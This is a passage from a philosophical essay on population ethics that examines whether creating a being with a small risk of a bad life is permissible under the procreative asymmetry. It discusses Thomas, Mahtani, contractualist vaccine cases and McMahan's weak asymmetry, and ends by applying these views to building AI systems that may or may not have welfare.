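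This defeats the general principle, but an objector could adopt a narrower one that applies only when the alternative is certain nonexistence. Creating nobody cannot be part of a cycle like the one in the table, because every option in the cycle must give Eve some chance of existing. Nebel does not claim to have a complete theory that avoids the antinatalist verdicts, though he names some candidates. The argument from the sure life at 1 is more direct because it also counts against the narrower principle. Nebel uses a similar step for miserable lives that contain some good things. Any such life, he says, is worse than some possible life with no good things and less frustration, and that life is worse than nonexistence. The reverse of this step applies to good lives that contain some frustration.

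Bader, in *The asymmetry*, reaches a similar verdict on risk. He also holds that a person's well-being matters only if she exists, but he concludes that neither a good life nor a bad one can be compared with nonexistence. He instead explains why we must not create bad lives by considering what happens when we shorten them. If a life gets steadily worse from its beginning, shortening it would always improve it, and the limit of such shortening is no life at all. An agent committed to making every such improvement could not consistently start the life. A good life creates no such conflict, but that is not a reason to start it.

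When the life is uncertain, Bader applies the test to its expected value up to each moment. Cutting Eve's life short after a few seconds would leave her with almost nothing in place of an expected 99.9899, so the agent would have no reason to do it. Creating Eve therefore passes, because the likely good life offsets the possible bad one. If her expected welfare were below zero, a life of almost no length would be better than the full life, and creating her would fail. Bader adds that only the number of people matters here, not who they are, so the two embryos get the same treatment as Eve's coin, which avoids the awkward distinction in Frick's view. The drawback is that the test is unusual. It depends on what an ideal agent would do if she could end the effects of her act at any moment, and it requires that a life have no shortest possible length, since otherwise the agent would be left with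 a minimal bad life that she could not shorten further.

### Does it cancel too much?

If something neutral can offset something bad, it may be able to offset a great deal of bad. Suppose one person exists at level 5, and we could add 99 people at level 0.01, for a total welfare of 5.99. By neutrality, this is not worse than adding nobody. Now suppose instead that all 100 people, including the original one, have lives at 0.1. The total is then 10 and everyone is equal, so by the principle that Mogensen used, this is an improvement on the unequal outcome. It follows that it is not worse to bring an existing person down from 5 to 0.1 as long as 99 people with barely good lives are also added.

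If adding people is neutral, an addition can also keep a benefit to an existing person from making the outcome better. Suppose an existing person would rise from 5 to 6 if we added someone at level 1. We would expect this outcome, (6, 1), to be better than adding nobody, since the existing person gains and the newcomer has a good life. But (5, 6), where the existing person stays at 5 and the newcomer is at 6, is plausibly better than (6, 1), and by neutrality (5, 6) is not better than adding nobody. So (6, 1) isn't better than adding nobody either.

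Broome rejects neutrality because of such effects. We ordinarily expect a neutral thing to leave the value of everything else unchanged. Greedy neutrality also defeats the purpose of the idea. In a passage Frick quotes, Broome observes that when we judge the value of making roads safer, we ignore the well-being of all the descendants of the people we save. That would be reasonable if extra people made no difference. But if their existence can cancel gains and losses to others, we have to count them before we can say whether anything has become better or worse. A page on his work from Harvard's Edmond J. Safra Center for Ethics, *John Broome, "Weighing Lives"*, also concludes that this kind of neutrality does not let us ignore changes in population.

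Some philosophers sympathetic to neutrality still worry about its scope. *Critical Levels, Critical Ranges, and Imprecise Exchange Rates* discusses views on which adding a life within a certain welfare range makes the new population incommensurate with the old one, and objects that some of these views make neutrality "implausibly greedy". In *Broome and the Intuition of Neutrality*, Rabinowicz (2009) replies to Broome that the intuition can be defended if we interpret it correctly.

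Most of these troubling cases trade one person's welfare against another's. They assume that a loss to an existing person can be outweighed by gains to people who would otherwise have had less, or would not have existed. The argument about Eve instead compares prospects for a single being, and it requires only that a 99.99% chance of a great life be better for her than a certainty of a barely good one. Someone could therefore reject the trade-offs between people and accept offsetting for Eve. The closest thing to excessive greed in her case is the near-even gamble, which is also not worse than nonexistence if ranking by expected welfare puts it above a sure life at 1. Anyone troubled by that can rank the gamble lower, but would then have to rank it lower for an existing person too.

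Broome's alternative, which keeps the Decomposition Principle and rejects neutrality, does not help the objector either. If he is right, the value version of the asymmetry is false, and at least some good lives make the world better. That may be a serious objection to the asymmetry, but it is different from the charge that the asymmetry forbids creating Eve. To make that charge in terms of value, an objector has to assume both neutrality about her good life and the Decomposition Principle about her risk, and these cannot both be true given transitivity and the ranking of her prospects.

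## What follows when many beings are created?

Suppose that the agent creates a million beings, each with her own independent coin and the same prospects as Eve. Each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a life at −1, so the agent should expect

1,000,000 × 0.0001 = 100

bad lives. The actual number will almost certainly fall between 70 and 130, and the chance that nobody has a bad life is less than 1 in 10⁴³. With Eve alone, the agent could be nearly sure that nobody would have a complaint. With a million, she can be nearly sure that about a hundred people will.

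This rules out defending the creation of Eve by treating a 1 in 10,000 chance as zero. The Expectational Asymmetry still permits the agent to create all million beings, because each has an expected welfare of 99.9899. The rule of least expected harm forbids creating them, as it forbids creating Eve, but the expected harm is now 100 units rather than 0.0001.

One argument for extending the permission from one being to many supposes that the agent creates them one after another. No creation affects anyone already created, so if she may create Eve, she may create the next being too, however Eve's coin landed. She could create a million this way without acting wrongly at any step, and it would be odd if creating them all at once were wrong. Permissions sometimes fail to add up because the acts interact. You may take a fish from a small pond but not every fish, because each one you take makes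 the next a greater loss. The creations don't interact in this way. Still, someone who thinks that the near certainty of a hundred complaints matters will doubt that the agent may ignore it because she acts in small steps.

### The extinction argument

Holtug's objection to the asymmetry has the same form on a larger scale. He imagines that the last few people on earth can either have children and repopulate it or let humanity end, and that they would be equally happy either way. If they repopulated it, perhaps one in 100,000 people would be miserable, or 80,000 in a population of eight billion. Holtug argues that, if the asymmetry holds, their misery counts against creating them while "the happiness of the rest would count for nothing". Extinction would then be better, which he finds very hard to believe. R. I. Sikora had discussed a similar case in 1978.

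The antinatalism that Roberts (2025) describes in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition* goes further. On that view, extinction is better even if all the additional people would be happy and their existence would make nobody else worse off. A believer in the asymmetry can reject that view, since she thinks it permissible to create happy people. Holtug's argument is a problem for her because it needs only a few miserable lives in an otherwise happy future. But his argument is about which outcome is better. To conclude that repopulating the earth would be *wrong*, she would also have to accept that we ought to bring about the better outcome.

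Knutsson (2015) agrees with Meacham that such examples bring in values other than welfare. To keep those values out, he suggests a larger version of Meacham's deity example, in which the deity could add 100,000 well-off people, rather than just one, along with one person whose life is not worth living.

That is a fairer test, and Meacham's view still requires the deity to add nobody. But the larger number makes this harder to accept. If the one bad life is only barely bad, refusing to create 100,000 excellent lives to avoid it seems excessive, even with nothing else at stake. Holtug's example is therefore weaker without the species, but it still has some force against Meacham's view.

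Mogensen's appeal to greedy neutrality is one reply to Holtug, but someone who accepts the gamble on Eve's behalf may still wonder whether other people's happiness can make up for a stranger's misery.

### Thomas's two mixed populations

Thomas connects the two questions through a pair of examples. In the one he numbers Case 10, there is no uncertainty.

| | Eve | Cain | Abel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create nobody | — | — | — |
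| Create all three | 10 | 10 | −1 |

The harm-minimisation view forbids creating the three, because Abel suffers one unit of harm and nobody suffers any if the agent creates nobody. Thomas proposes a different principle, the Group-Level Asymmetry, for choices between creating nobody and creating some additional people without affecting anyone else:

- If the additional people would certainly have bad lives on average, the agent ought not to create them.
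- If they would certainly have good lives on average, creating them is permissible but not required.

The average in Case 10 is (10 + 10 − 1) / 3 ≈ 6.33, so the agent may create all three or none. Thomas's slogan for this idea is that a good life can offset the harm of creating a bad one but cannot outweigh it.

In Case 11, the agent again creates either three people or nobody, but a coin toss determines who gets which life. The table shows what happens if she creates them. Suppose the coin is equally likely to land on heads, tails or its edge.

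| | Heads | Tails | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 10 | 10 | −1 |
| Bea | 10 | −1 | 10 |
| Cat | −1 | 10 | 10 |

Each row is a gamble like Eve's, with a two in three chance of a good life, a one in three chance of a slightly bad one, and an expected welfare of 6.33. Each column is a population like the one in Case 10, with two good lives and one slightly bad one. If the agent may create Eve because her prospects are good, she may create Ann, Bea and Cat for the same reason. But if Case 10 is forbidden because somebody ends up with a bad life, that reason also applies to Case 11. So it is hard to permit the gamble while forbidding the mixed population.

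### How the principles join them

Thomas turns this observation into a proof with the help of some general principles about when we must treat two choices alike.

*Personwise Supervenience* applies when two choices are the same from each person's point of view. Suppose the agent can create Ann and Bea, and a fair coin will determine how well their lives go. In one version, both have 10 on heads and −1 on tails. In the other, Ann has 10 on heads and −1 on tails, while Bea has the reverse. Either way, each has an even chance of 10 or −1 if the agent creates her, and does not exist otherwise. According to the principle, the agent may create them in one version only if she may in the other, so it doesn't matter whether Ann and Bea get the same outcome.

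*Statewise Supervenience* applies when two options give the same number of people the same welfare levels, however the uncertainty turns out. Suppose that in one option Ann is certain to have 10 and Bea is certain to have −1, while in the other a coin flip decides which of them has 10 and which has −1. Whether the coin lands heads or tails, both options leave one person with 10 and one with −1. The principle requires the same verdict on both, because it makes no difference who the unlucky person is.

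Thomas also assumes *Scale Invariance*, the principle that adding copies of everyone, each with the same welfare as the original in every outcome, does not change what the agent may do.

Every outcome in Cases 10 and 11 contains two people with welfare 10 and one with −1, so by Statewise Supervenience the two cases must receive the same verdict. By Personwise Supervenience, we can then replace Case 11 with a version in which all three people have 10 on heads or tails and −1 on the edge, since nobody's chances change. These three are copies of one another, so by Scale Invariance we can consider one of them alone. The result is Eve's gamble with different numbers. To get the original numbers, we would start with 10,000 people, one with −1 and the rest with 100. Their average welfare is 99.9899, which equals Eve's expected welfare.

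The same steps replace any group with one person who has an equal chance of each life in the group, so her expected welfare equals the group's average. Given the three principles, the Expectational and Group-Level Asymmetries are equivalent. Thomas is confident of the Expectational Asymmetry and takes this equivalence as an argument for the Group-Level Asymmetry. But someone who firmly believes that creating Abel is wrong could use it to argue that creating Eve is wrong. The principles also turn the harm-minimisation view into the rule of least expected harm, so a defender of that view who accepts them must also accept that creating Eve is wrong.

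The equivalence also means that objections to one principle apply to the other. The near-even gamble corresponds to a group of 51 people at 100 and 49 at −100. Their average is 2, so the Group-Level Asymmetry permits creating them. It also permits creating 99 people at −100 along with one person above 9,900. Many who would accept the gamble for themselves would object to these populations. Thomas notes that we could make the Expectational Asymmetry risk-averse, which would correspond to making the Group-Level Asymmetry inequality-averse. The cautious measure that squares the probability of the better outcome would forbid both the near-even gamble and the population of 51 and 49.

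Another cost concerns people who already exist. If good lives can justify creating a bad one, it is unclear why they can't also justify harming someone who exists anyway. Suppose Adam has 10 if the agent creates nobody and 9 if she creates Eve and Cain, each at 9. The harm-minimisation view forbids creating them because that would harm Adam, and many theorists agree. But under Thomas's principles, this choice corresponds to one between giving a single person a life at 9 for certain and giving her only a chance of a life at 10. He finds it plausible that either option is permissible in that case. If so, the agent may also make Adam slightly worse off to create the others. Thomas does not commit himself on this point.

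### One person under several descriptions

One might resist the argument by saying that Cases 10 and 11 differ, because in Case 10 the agent knows that Abel will have a bad life, whereas in Case 11 nobody is certain to have one. An objection from the philosopher Anna Mahtani makes it hard to rely on this difference.

Suppose that the agent has three frozen embryos, which would become Eve, Cain and Abel, but the labels have fallen off. She calls the embryos Ann, Bea and Cat, after their places on the shelf. She knows that Abel's life would be bad, and each embryo has a one in three chance of being Abel. If the choice is described using the names Eve, Cain and Abel, it is Case 10, in which one person is certain to have a bad life. If it is described using the names Ann, Bea and Cat, it is Case 11, in which everyone has good prospects. The act, the people and the agent's knowledge are the same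 under both descriptions.

Mahtani (2017) argues in *The ex ante pareto principle* that a person's prospects can depend on how we pick her out. The principle that one option is better than another if it gives everyone better prospects therefore gives inconsistent results unless we restrict the descriptions. *Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* argues that almost every policy choice allows rival sets of descriptions for the same people. Thomas draws on Mahtani to argue that we can't easily pick out a privileged set, and that anyone who rejects Statewise Supervenience must explain what is wrong with redescribing the people. He admits that redescribing them looks suspicious.

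Mahtani's *Names that contain multitudes* recommends that such principles refer explicitly to all the possible descriptions. For creation, a strict rule of this kind would require every being to have good prospects under every description. The rule would permit creating Eve alone, but not the million, because "the least fortunate of the million" is almost certain to have a life at −1. Under this rule, permission to create one being would therefore not imply permission to create many.

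*The Reflection Principle and the Ex-Ante Pareto Principle* (2024) contains the objection that Mahtani's approach would block fair lotteries, because in any lottery "the person who will lose" has no chance of winning. If that description doesn't settle whether a lottery is fair, we need a reason to let "the least fortunate of the million" settle whether the agent may create the million.

### Who is compensated?

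Even if we set these puzzles aside, Eve and Abel differ in a way that seems to matter. Eve bears the risk of a bad life, but she will also probably have the great life. In Case 10, Abel has the bad life, while Eve and Cain have the good ones. If Eve is unlucky, the agent can tell her that she had an excellent chance of a great life, but the agent can tell Abel only that other people are doing well.

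This is a form of the separateness of persons objection, which John Rawls made famous as a criticism of utilitarianism. A person can often reasonably accept a loss for a greater gain to herself. It does not follow that we may impose a loss on one person for a greater gain to someone else, because no single person receives both the loss and the gain.

The objection applies directly to Thomas's theorem. In a comment on Pablo's (2019) forum post, *Teruji Thomas, 'The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term'*, MichaelStJules observes that the proof treats every choice as if one person had an equal chance of being anyone affected. He is sceptical of treating "every interpersonal tradeoff" as a personal one. He adds that people who care about fairness can reject either supervenience principle. Someone who thinks everyone deserves a fair chance in advance will prefer tossing a coin between Ann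 and Bea to giving Ann the good life, although Statewise Supervenience treats these alike. Someone who cares about fairness in the final outcome will prefer that Ann and Bea have the same luck, although Personwise Supervenience treats this the same as their having opposite luck.

Thomas sets such concerns aside by limiting his principles to reasons of impartial beneficence. That is reasonable for a total utilitarian who wants to add a permission not to create happy people. But many people accept the asymmetry because of the complaint rationale. For them, whether Abel can complain is central to the theory, so they can't set it aside as a separate matter of fairness.

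The opposite reply is that the boundary between persons matters less than we think. In *Persons, Populations, and Value*, Kowalczyk (2020) gives arguments in the style of Derek Parfit that personal identity is morally unimportant. If he is right, a good life for Eve might make up for a bad life for Abel much as a good outcome for Eve makes up for her risk of a bad one. But this reply is hard to reconcile with a complaint-based asymmetry, which requires a particular person who can complain.

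### The dispute among contractualists

Contractualists have debated a closely related question. Following T. M. Scanlon, they hold that an act is right if it is justifiable to each person, and they compare complaints one at a time instead of adding them up. They disagree about whether to measure a complaint by the person's prospects or by what actually happens to her. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, explains the disagreement with an example of Frick's. A virus will kill a million children unless we produce one of three vaccines.

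| | What the vaccine does | Strongest complaint ex ante | Strongest complaint ex post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine 1 | Every child lives, with one leg paralysed | Paralysis | Paralysis |
| Vaccine 2 | Each child independently has a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death | A 0.1% chance of death | Death |
| Vaccine 3 | 999,000 children live in full health and 1,000 known children die | Death | Death |

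Frick judges ex ante and chooses Vaccine 2. An ex post contractualist chooses Vaccine 1, because with Vaccine 2 it is practically certain that some child will die. On Frick's view, knowing that someone will die is different from knowing of a particular person that they will die. The million coin tosses resemble Vaccine 2 and Case 10 resembles Vaccine 3, so judging ex ante seems to give the separateness objector the verdict she wants, that the agent may create the million but not Abel.

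Frick supports his view by considering one child at a time. Let full health be worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0. Vaccine 1 gives the child 8, and Vaccine 2 gives her an expected value of 0.999 × 10 = 9.99. If we cared only about her, we would choose Vaccine 2, and the same is true of every other child. Refusing it would deny each child her best option because some child will die. Rüger rejects the conclusion but admits that he finds this argument very seductive.

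Rüger replies that the ex ante view gives too much weight to ignorance. A villain has put 26 hostages in glass boxes, 25 of them made of extra-heavy glass. You must let him shoot either at the ordinary box, killing the hostage inside, or at the other 25, injuring those hostages and lowering each one's welfare from 10 to 9.5. If you can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box, any contractualist will say you should save her. Now suppose the boxes are opaque. Each hostage has a 1 in 26 chance of being in the ordinary box, so her expected welfare is 9.62 if he shoots at that box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others. On the ex ante view, you should now let him kill whoever is in the ordinary box. Rüger cannot see why opaque glass should make this difference.

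The same thing happens with the unlabelled embryos. The ex ante view forbids the agent to create all three if she knows which embryo will become Abel, but permits it if the labels have fallen off. An agent who wanted to create them would then have a reason to avoid reading the labels. Frick can answer that a justification has to draw on what the agent could reasonably find out. He thinks we can still justify the vaccine to each child when identifying the doomed children would be very expensive. That answer excuses ignorance that would be expensive to remove, but not ignorance the agent has chosen. It also does not affect Rüger's hostage case, where you cannot find out who is in the box.

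Considering one person at a time also helps less when risks differ. The routine activities discussed in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* do not impose equal risks on everyone. Suppose that nearly all the risk among the million falls on a hundred identifiable beings, each with a 99.9% chance of a life at −1 and a 0.1% chance of a life at 100. Their expected welfare is 0.1 − 0.999 = −0.899, so the ex ante view forbids creating them. The Group-Level Asymmetry permits creating the whole million, whose average is still about 99.99. The agent could satisfy both principles by leaving out the hundred. If she could not create the rest without them, she would have to choose between the two.

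Suikkanen's *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* proposes counting both the harms that people actually suffer and the risks they live under. For the vaccines, this gives weight to features that each side neglects. It seems to strengthen the case against creation, because beings who never exist neither suffer harm nor live under risk.

The analogy with the vaccines fails here. If we refuse Vaccine 2, a million children each lose the use of a leg and can complain that we denied them a better option, but if the agent refuses to create the million beings, nobody can complain. An ex post contractualist who forbids the creation therefore has no complaint to weigh against the hundred bad lives and reaches Holtug's conclusion. Frick's argument is also weaker here, because a believer in the asymmetry may deny that being created is better for a being than never existing.

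Beard and Kaczmarek (2020), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, argue that nothing in contractualism itself rules out claims to be created. They draw on Parfit's view that coming into existence can be good for someone without being *better* for her than not existing, and stress that such claims need not be equivalent to those of people who already exist. Contractualists would then compare one being's claim to a life at 100 with another's complaint about a life at −1, and even a heavily discounted claim might win. But the claim to a life at 100 would remain even if there were no risk, so it would count in favour of creating a being certain to be happy.

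## Would a weaker asymmetry avoid the problem?

If a being's claim to a good life counts in favour of creating it, the strict asymmetry is false, but the weak asymmetry may still be true. On the weak asymmetry, good lives count in favour of creation, but less than equally bad lives count against it. Eve's almost certain great life could then be a reason to create her that outweighs her tiny risk of a bad life. Defenders would no longer need reasons that offset this risk without favouring her creation.

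### Harming, benefiting and priority

McMahan reached the weak asymmetry while looking for a defence of the strict one. Most people think that the reason not to harm someone is stronger than the reason to give someone an equal benefit. If we harm a miserable person by creating her, and merely fail to benefit a happy person by not creating her, the procreative asymmetry might be an instance of this difference. McMahan denies that creating someone can make her worse off, so he relies on a second sense of "harm", in which we harm a person by causing her to be in a state that is bad for her on the whole.

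Someone might object that if we don't create the happy person, nobody goes without a benefit. McMahan replies that if we don't create the miserable person, nobody escapes a harm either. If the lack of an existing person means that the general reason to benefit people doesn't apply to creating the happy person, then the general reason not to harm people doesn't apply to creating the miserable one. If both reasons do apply, the argument supports only a weaker asymmetry than the defender wanted, because common sense holds that the reason to benefit people is *weaker* than the reason not to harm them, but still exists.

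In a later paper, McMahan (2024), in *Thou Shalt Not Create; But If Thou Dost, Thou Shalt Kill?*, endorsed the weak asymmetry himself. He ranks four reasons, from strongest to weakest:

1. not to harm someone who exists anyway
2. not to create someone whose life contains an equal harm
3. to give an equal benefit to someone who exists anyway
4. to create someone whose life contains an equal benefit

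McMahan thinks that when the alternative is that a person never exists, harms to that person matter almost as much as they otherwise would, but benefits matter much less. The difference in weight between harms and benefits is therefore greater when creating people than in other cases, though he does not say how much greater.

Holtug (2007), in *On Giving Priority to Possible Future People*, derives the weak asymmetry from prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. Each extra unit of welfare in a good life then counts slightly less than the one before, and each further unit below zero counts slightly more. A life at −100 is therefore worse than a life at 100 is good. The extra weight on a bad life grows as the life gets worse, rather than staying fixed.

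### The weighted rule

The simplest version of the weak asymmetry uses a fixed weight. Let *k* be that weight, and let *p*, *g* and *b* stand, as before, for the chance of the bad life and the sizes of the good and bad lives. Creation is favourable when

(1 − *p*) × *g* > *k* × *p* × *b*.

For Eve, *p* is 0.0001, *g* is 100 and *b* is 1.

| Weight on bad lives (*k*) | In favour | Against | Balance |
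|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.99 | 0.0001 | 99.9899 |
| 10 | 99.99 | 0.001 | 99.989 |
| 1,000 | 99.99 | 0.1 | 99.89 |
| 999,900 | 99.99 | 99.99 | 0 |

Creating Eve counts as unfavourable only if the weight *k* is above 999,900. If *k* were a million, a single life at −1 would outweigh 999,999 lives at level 1. Few people who think harms matter more than benefits think harms should be weighted that heavily.

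The two sides balance when the weight is ((1 − *p*) × *g*) / (*p* × *b*). This weight differs greatly among the other gambles.

| Chance and level of the bad life | Good life | Balancing weight |
|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of −1 | 100 | 900 |
| 1 in 10,000 chance of −10,000 | 100 | 99.99 |
| 1 in 10,000 chance of −1 | 0.01 | 99.99 |
| 95% chance of −1 | 100 | 5.26 |
| 49% chance of −100 | 100 | 1.04 |

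A weight of 10 fits common reactions fairly well. It counts against the near-even gamble and the gamble with a 95% chance of a bad life, and in favour of the rest. A fixed weight would have to be at least 100 to count against the 1 in 10,000 chance of extreme misery. But a weight of 100 has the same drawback as extreme risk aversion, since it counts against having any child with more than about a 1% chance of a bad life, when the bad life would be as bad as the good life would be good.

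A weight that grows with misery, like Holtug's, can avoid this. As a very crude example, suppose each unit of welfare between 0 and −100 counts double and each unit below −100 counts 200 times. A life at −10,000 then counts as −1,980,200, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of it counts as about −198, which outweighs a nearly certain life at 100. On these weights, a child whose life would be at either 100 or −100 is still worth creating if the chance of the bad life is below one in three.

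The weak asymmetry also answers Holtug's extinction argument, which is why he prefers it to the strict version. If one person in 100,000 would be miserable, there would be 99,999 happy people for each miserable one. If the good and bad lives are equal in size, extinction is better only if *k* is above 99,999.

The rule weights each possible life before averaging, so it judges Eve's creation *ex post*. If the agent averaged first, the coin toss and the near-even gamble would both have positive expected welfare, so the extra weight on negative welfare would not apply. Weighting first can conflict with Eve's interests. With *k* at 10, a certain life at 1 has a value of 1, while the near-even gamble has a value of 51 − 490 = −439, even though its expected welfare is higher. A prioritarian accepts this conflict for existing people too, but someone who applies the weight only to creation has to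 explain why existing people should be treated differently.

### What the weak asymmetry costs

If a being is certain to have a good life, *p* is zero and the rule reduces to *g* > 0. There is then some reason to create the being, however large *k* is, whereas under the strict asymmetry there is none.

In the risky creation case, this reason may become a duty. The objector had to assume that an unopposed moral reason against an act, even one with a strength of only 0.0001, makes the act wrong. With *k* at 1,000, the weighted balance in favour of creating Eve is 99.89, and nothing else is at stake. If the assumption holds, it is wrong *not* to create her. The weak asymmetry then replaces an implausible prohibition with a requirement that many people would also reject. McMahan observed in 2024 that even people who accept a reason to create happy people mostly recoil at the idea that it becomes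 a duty when nothing opposes it.

Earl distinguishes requiring reasons from commendatory ones, which make an act good to do but not obligatory. If good lives supply only commendatory reasons, creating Eve would be admirable and declining to create her would be permissible. Like Pummer's view, this is compatible with the asymmetry about obligations, but it again raises McMahan's question of why good things should lack a force that bad things have.

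Another way to reduce the drawback is to discount good lives instead of adding weight to bad ones. In Eve's case, both methods give the same answer about whether creation is favourable, because dividing the good by 1,000 produces the same ratio of good to bad as multiplying the bad by 1,000. They differ when the agent could help existing people instead. If only bad lives get extra weight, creating someone at level 100 matters as much as giving an existing person 100 units. If the value of good lives is divided by 1,000, it matters as much as giving an existing person 0.1 units.

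Even with the discount, creating enough happy people can matter more than saving a life. Suppose that saving an existing person's life would give her 50 more units of welfare. Creating 500 people at level 100 would matter as much, and creating 501 would matter more. In 2009, McMahan listed this kind of result among the drawbacks of the weak asymmetry, along with a moral presumption against abortion on the ground that abortion prevents a happy person from existing. He found such claims "very difficult to believe", though perhaps not impossible to accept.

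Holtug's version is harder to accept here, because it does not give less weight to people who do not yet exist. Suppose we can either create someone with ten units of welfare or give ten units to an existing person whose life is already good. Holtug points out that prioritarianism favours creating the new person, because their units start from zero, where they count for most. He also accepts that a large enough population with lives barely worth living is better than ten billion people with very good lives, even if its total welfare is lower.

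McMahan's version raises a further difficulty if harms get extra weight within a life as well as between possible lives. Suppose that *k* is 2. A life with 60 units of good and 40 of bad is worth living, but its weighted value is 60 − 80 = −20, so there is a reason not to create it. A life with 30 units of good and 40 of bad is not worth living, and its weighted value is 30 − 80 = −50. The reason not to create three people with the first kind of life, with a strength of 60, is then stronger than the reason not to create one person with the second kind, with a strength of 50. Gustaf Arrhenius calls results like this a "Sadistic Conclusion", and in 2024 McMahan conceded that his view may imply one, though he thinks it may be possible to resist. The weighted rule above avoids it by applying *k* only to whole lives that are bad overall. Anyone who uses the rule that way must explain why lives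 that are bad overall deserve extra weight but the bad parts within a life do not.

### Chappell's apple

These costs matter less if the strict asymmetry was never very attractive. Chappell (2016), in *Rethinking the Asymmetry*, accepts the weak asymmetry and argues that the strict one only seems intuitive because we confuse it with other claims. He starts from the claim that it is good for "awesome" lives to exist, meaning lives that go very well by whatever standard we accept. He suspects that people deny this because they fear it implies a duty to have children. But an act can be good without being required. For example, we are not obliged to give all we can to the global poor, because that is too much to demand, not because their welfare doesn't matter.

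Chappell explains the lack of a duty to have children in the same way. Pregnancy is arguably more demanding than giving up a kidney, and then someone has to raise the child. A duty not to have a miserable child is easy to bear, since no decent person would want to have one. This difference in burden explains our ordinary judgements, but that difference would disappear if creating people were easy.

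To test this, Chappell imagines that a colony of flourishing people will come into existence in a distant, inaccessible place unless you pick and eat a particular apple. He thinks you clearly have good reason to leave the apple alone, and that eating it would plausibly be wrong. The risky creation case is similar because creating Eve also places no burden on the agent. If Chappell is right, the strict asymmetry has no intuitive support in the kind of case the objection uses.

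Chappell also considers an argument for the strict asymmetry from Roberts. Suppose that Ann exists and her life is barely worth living. It seems clear that we should help her rather than create Ben, even if Ben's life would contain as much welfare as Ann would gain. Roberts explains this by giving no weight to what Ben loses by never existing. Chappell thinks the example shows only that Ben's loss has less weight. Ann's being badly off may also be part of the explanation, because he finds the answer less clear when the existing person is already doing very well.

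If some weight depends on whether a person exists independently of our choice, Chappell has a reason to apply the discount only to good lives. Suppose we discount the misery of Moe, a possible person, and create him to spare Ann a smaller harm. Moe is now actual, his misery has full weight, and we regret the choice, as we could have predicted. A principle against predictably regrettable acts therefore rules out discounting misery. The weak asymmetry follows, because the principle does not rule out discounting a possible person's happiness. If we decline to create him, he never becomes actual.

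In the apple case, the colony is already on its way and eating the apple would stop it. Chappell chose this version because we avoid creating a miserable person by refraining from something, and he thinks a fair comparison should also involve refraining. One reply for a defender of the strict asymmetry is to ask what we would say if the colony appeared only when somebody ate the apple. Anyone who feels less strongly about that version may have been reacting partly to the interference. Chappell thinks the two versions amount to much the same.

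The colony is also a society, so a defender could say that we value its culture or achievements apart from its members' welfare. Replacing the colony with one person removes those values, but it also returns us to the case of Eve, where the defender's intuition is that declining to create her is permissible. Chappell needs the reader to share his judgement about her case as well.

The philosopher Thornley says that intuitions about neutrality towards good lives "run both ways", and that neutrality seems less appealing when we consider the joy, knowledge and love such lives could contain. *Critique of MacAskill's "Is It Good to Make Happy People?"* quotes a summary by the philosopher William MacAskill of a study in which people were as positive about creating a new happy person as negative about creating a new unhappy one. Taken at face value, this survey evidence counts against both the strict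 and the weak asymmetry, because it suggests that *k* is 1. But people can think it good to create someone without thinking that anyone has to, so the finding has little bearing on the asymmetry about obligations.

### Comparison with the total view

If *k* is 1, the weighted rule gives the same ranking as the total utilitarian view. McMahan thinks a simple argument supports giving good and bad lives equal weight. Creating a miserable person is bad for that person, which gives us a reason not to do it. Creating a happy person is good for that person in the same way, so we should have an equally strong reason to do it. McMahan finds this argument hard to resist but its implications unacceptable. For instance, a whole life usually contains more good than the remainder of a life already under way, so failing to create a happy person might be worse, impersonally, than killing an existing one.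 The weak asymmetry makes such comparisons less extreme but does not remove them.

The next table compares the positions, with *k* at 10 for the weak asymmetry.

| | Eve's coin toss | Near-even gamble | Certain life at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule of least expected harm | Wrong to create | Wrong to create | Optional |
| Expectational Asymmetry | Optional | Optional | Optional |
| Weak asymmetry | Reason to create | Reason not to create | Reason to create |
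| Total view | Ought to create | Ought to create | Ought to create |

The judgement that the agent *may* create Eve counts against the rule of least expected harm and is compatible with the other three positions. We can't use it to determine whether *k* is 1, 10 or 1,000, because the value of her great life easily outweighs the harm at each of those weights. The near-even gamble is a better test of *k*, since even a *k* of 1.05 counts against taking it.

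The choice between the Expectational Asymmetry and the total view depends on whether the agent may decline to create Eve when creating her would require no sacrifice. The coin makes almost no difference to that question, and the same disagreement arises about a being whose life is certain to be good. Someone who feels no pull towards creating that being has little reason to accept the weak asymmetry because of Eve, since the Expectational Asymmetry already permits creating Eve. Anyone who shares Chappell's reaction to the apple already had a reason to reject the strict asymmetry, even without risk.

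## How do the prospects change when the being is an AI system?

In the risky creation case, Eve is sure to exist if the agent creates her, and only the quality of her life is in doubt. Someone who builds an AI system doesn't know whether it will have a good life, a bad life, or, like a calculator, no welfare at all.

For the theories compared here, this third outcome is like nonexistence. The machine exists, but nothing can go well or badly for it, so the table should show a dash (no welfare level) rather than a zero.

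This may well be the most likely outcome for present systems. Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, thinks they could be moral patients, beings whose interests matter in their own right, only if most mainstream theories of morality or cognition are wrong, or if the systems satisfy those theories in some non-obvious way. He finds later designs harder to assess.

The doubt also differs in kind from the doubt in Eve's case, where the coin lands after the agent acts. Whether a given AI design produces a subject, and whether that subject suffers, presumably depends on facts that are already fixed but unknown. Thomas's principles cover both cases, since his probabilities represent what the agent knows. But it is harder to tell an unlucky AI system that it had excellent prospects. The unlucky Eve would have had a great life if the coin had landed differently, whereas the unlucky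 system may never have had such a chance. Its builder can say only that the evidence suggested it would have a good life, which is a poor answer if she could easily have found out more.

### Three invented gambles

Suppose an agent can build one of these systems or build nothing, and nobody else is affected. The figures are invented and only illustrate what the theories imply.

| | No welfare subject | Good life | Bad life |
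|---|---|---|---|
| Promising system | 90% | 9.9% chance of 100 | 0.1% chance of −1 |
| Balanced system | 90% | 5% chance of 10 | 5% chance of −10 |
| Unpromising system | 90% | 4% chance of 10 | 6% chance of −10 |

The promising system is the closest to Eve. Only the bad life involves any harm, so the expected harm of building it is

0.9 × 0 + 0.099 × 0 + 0.001 × 1 = 0.001.

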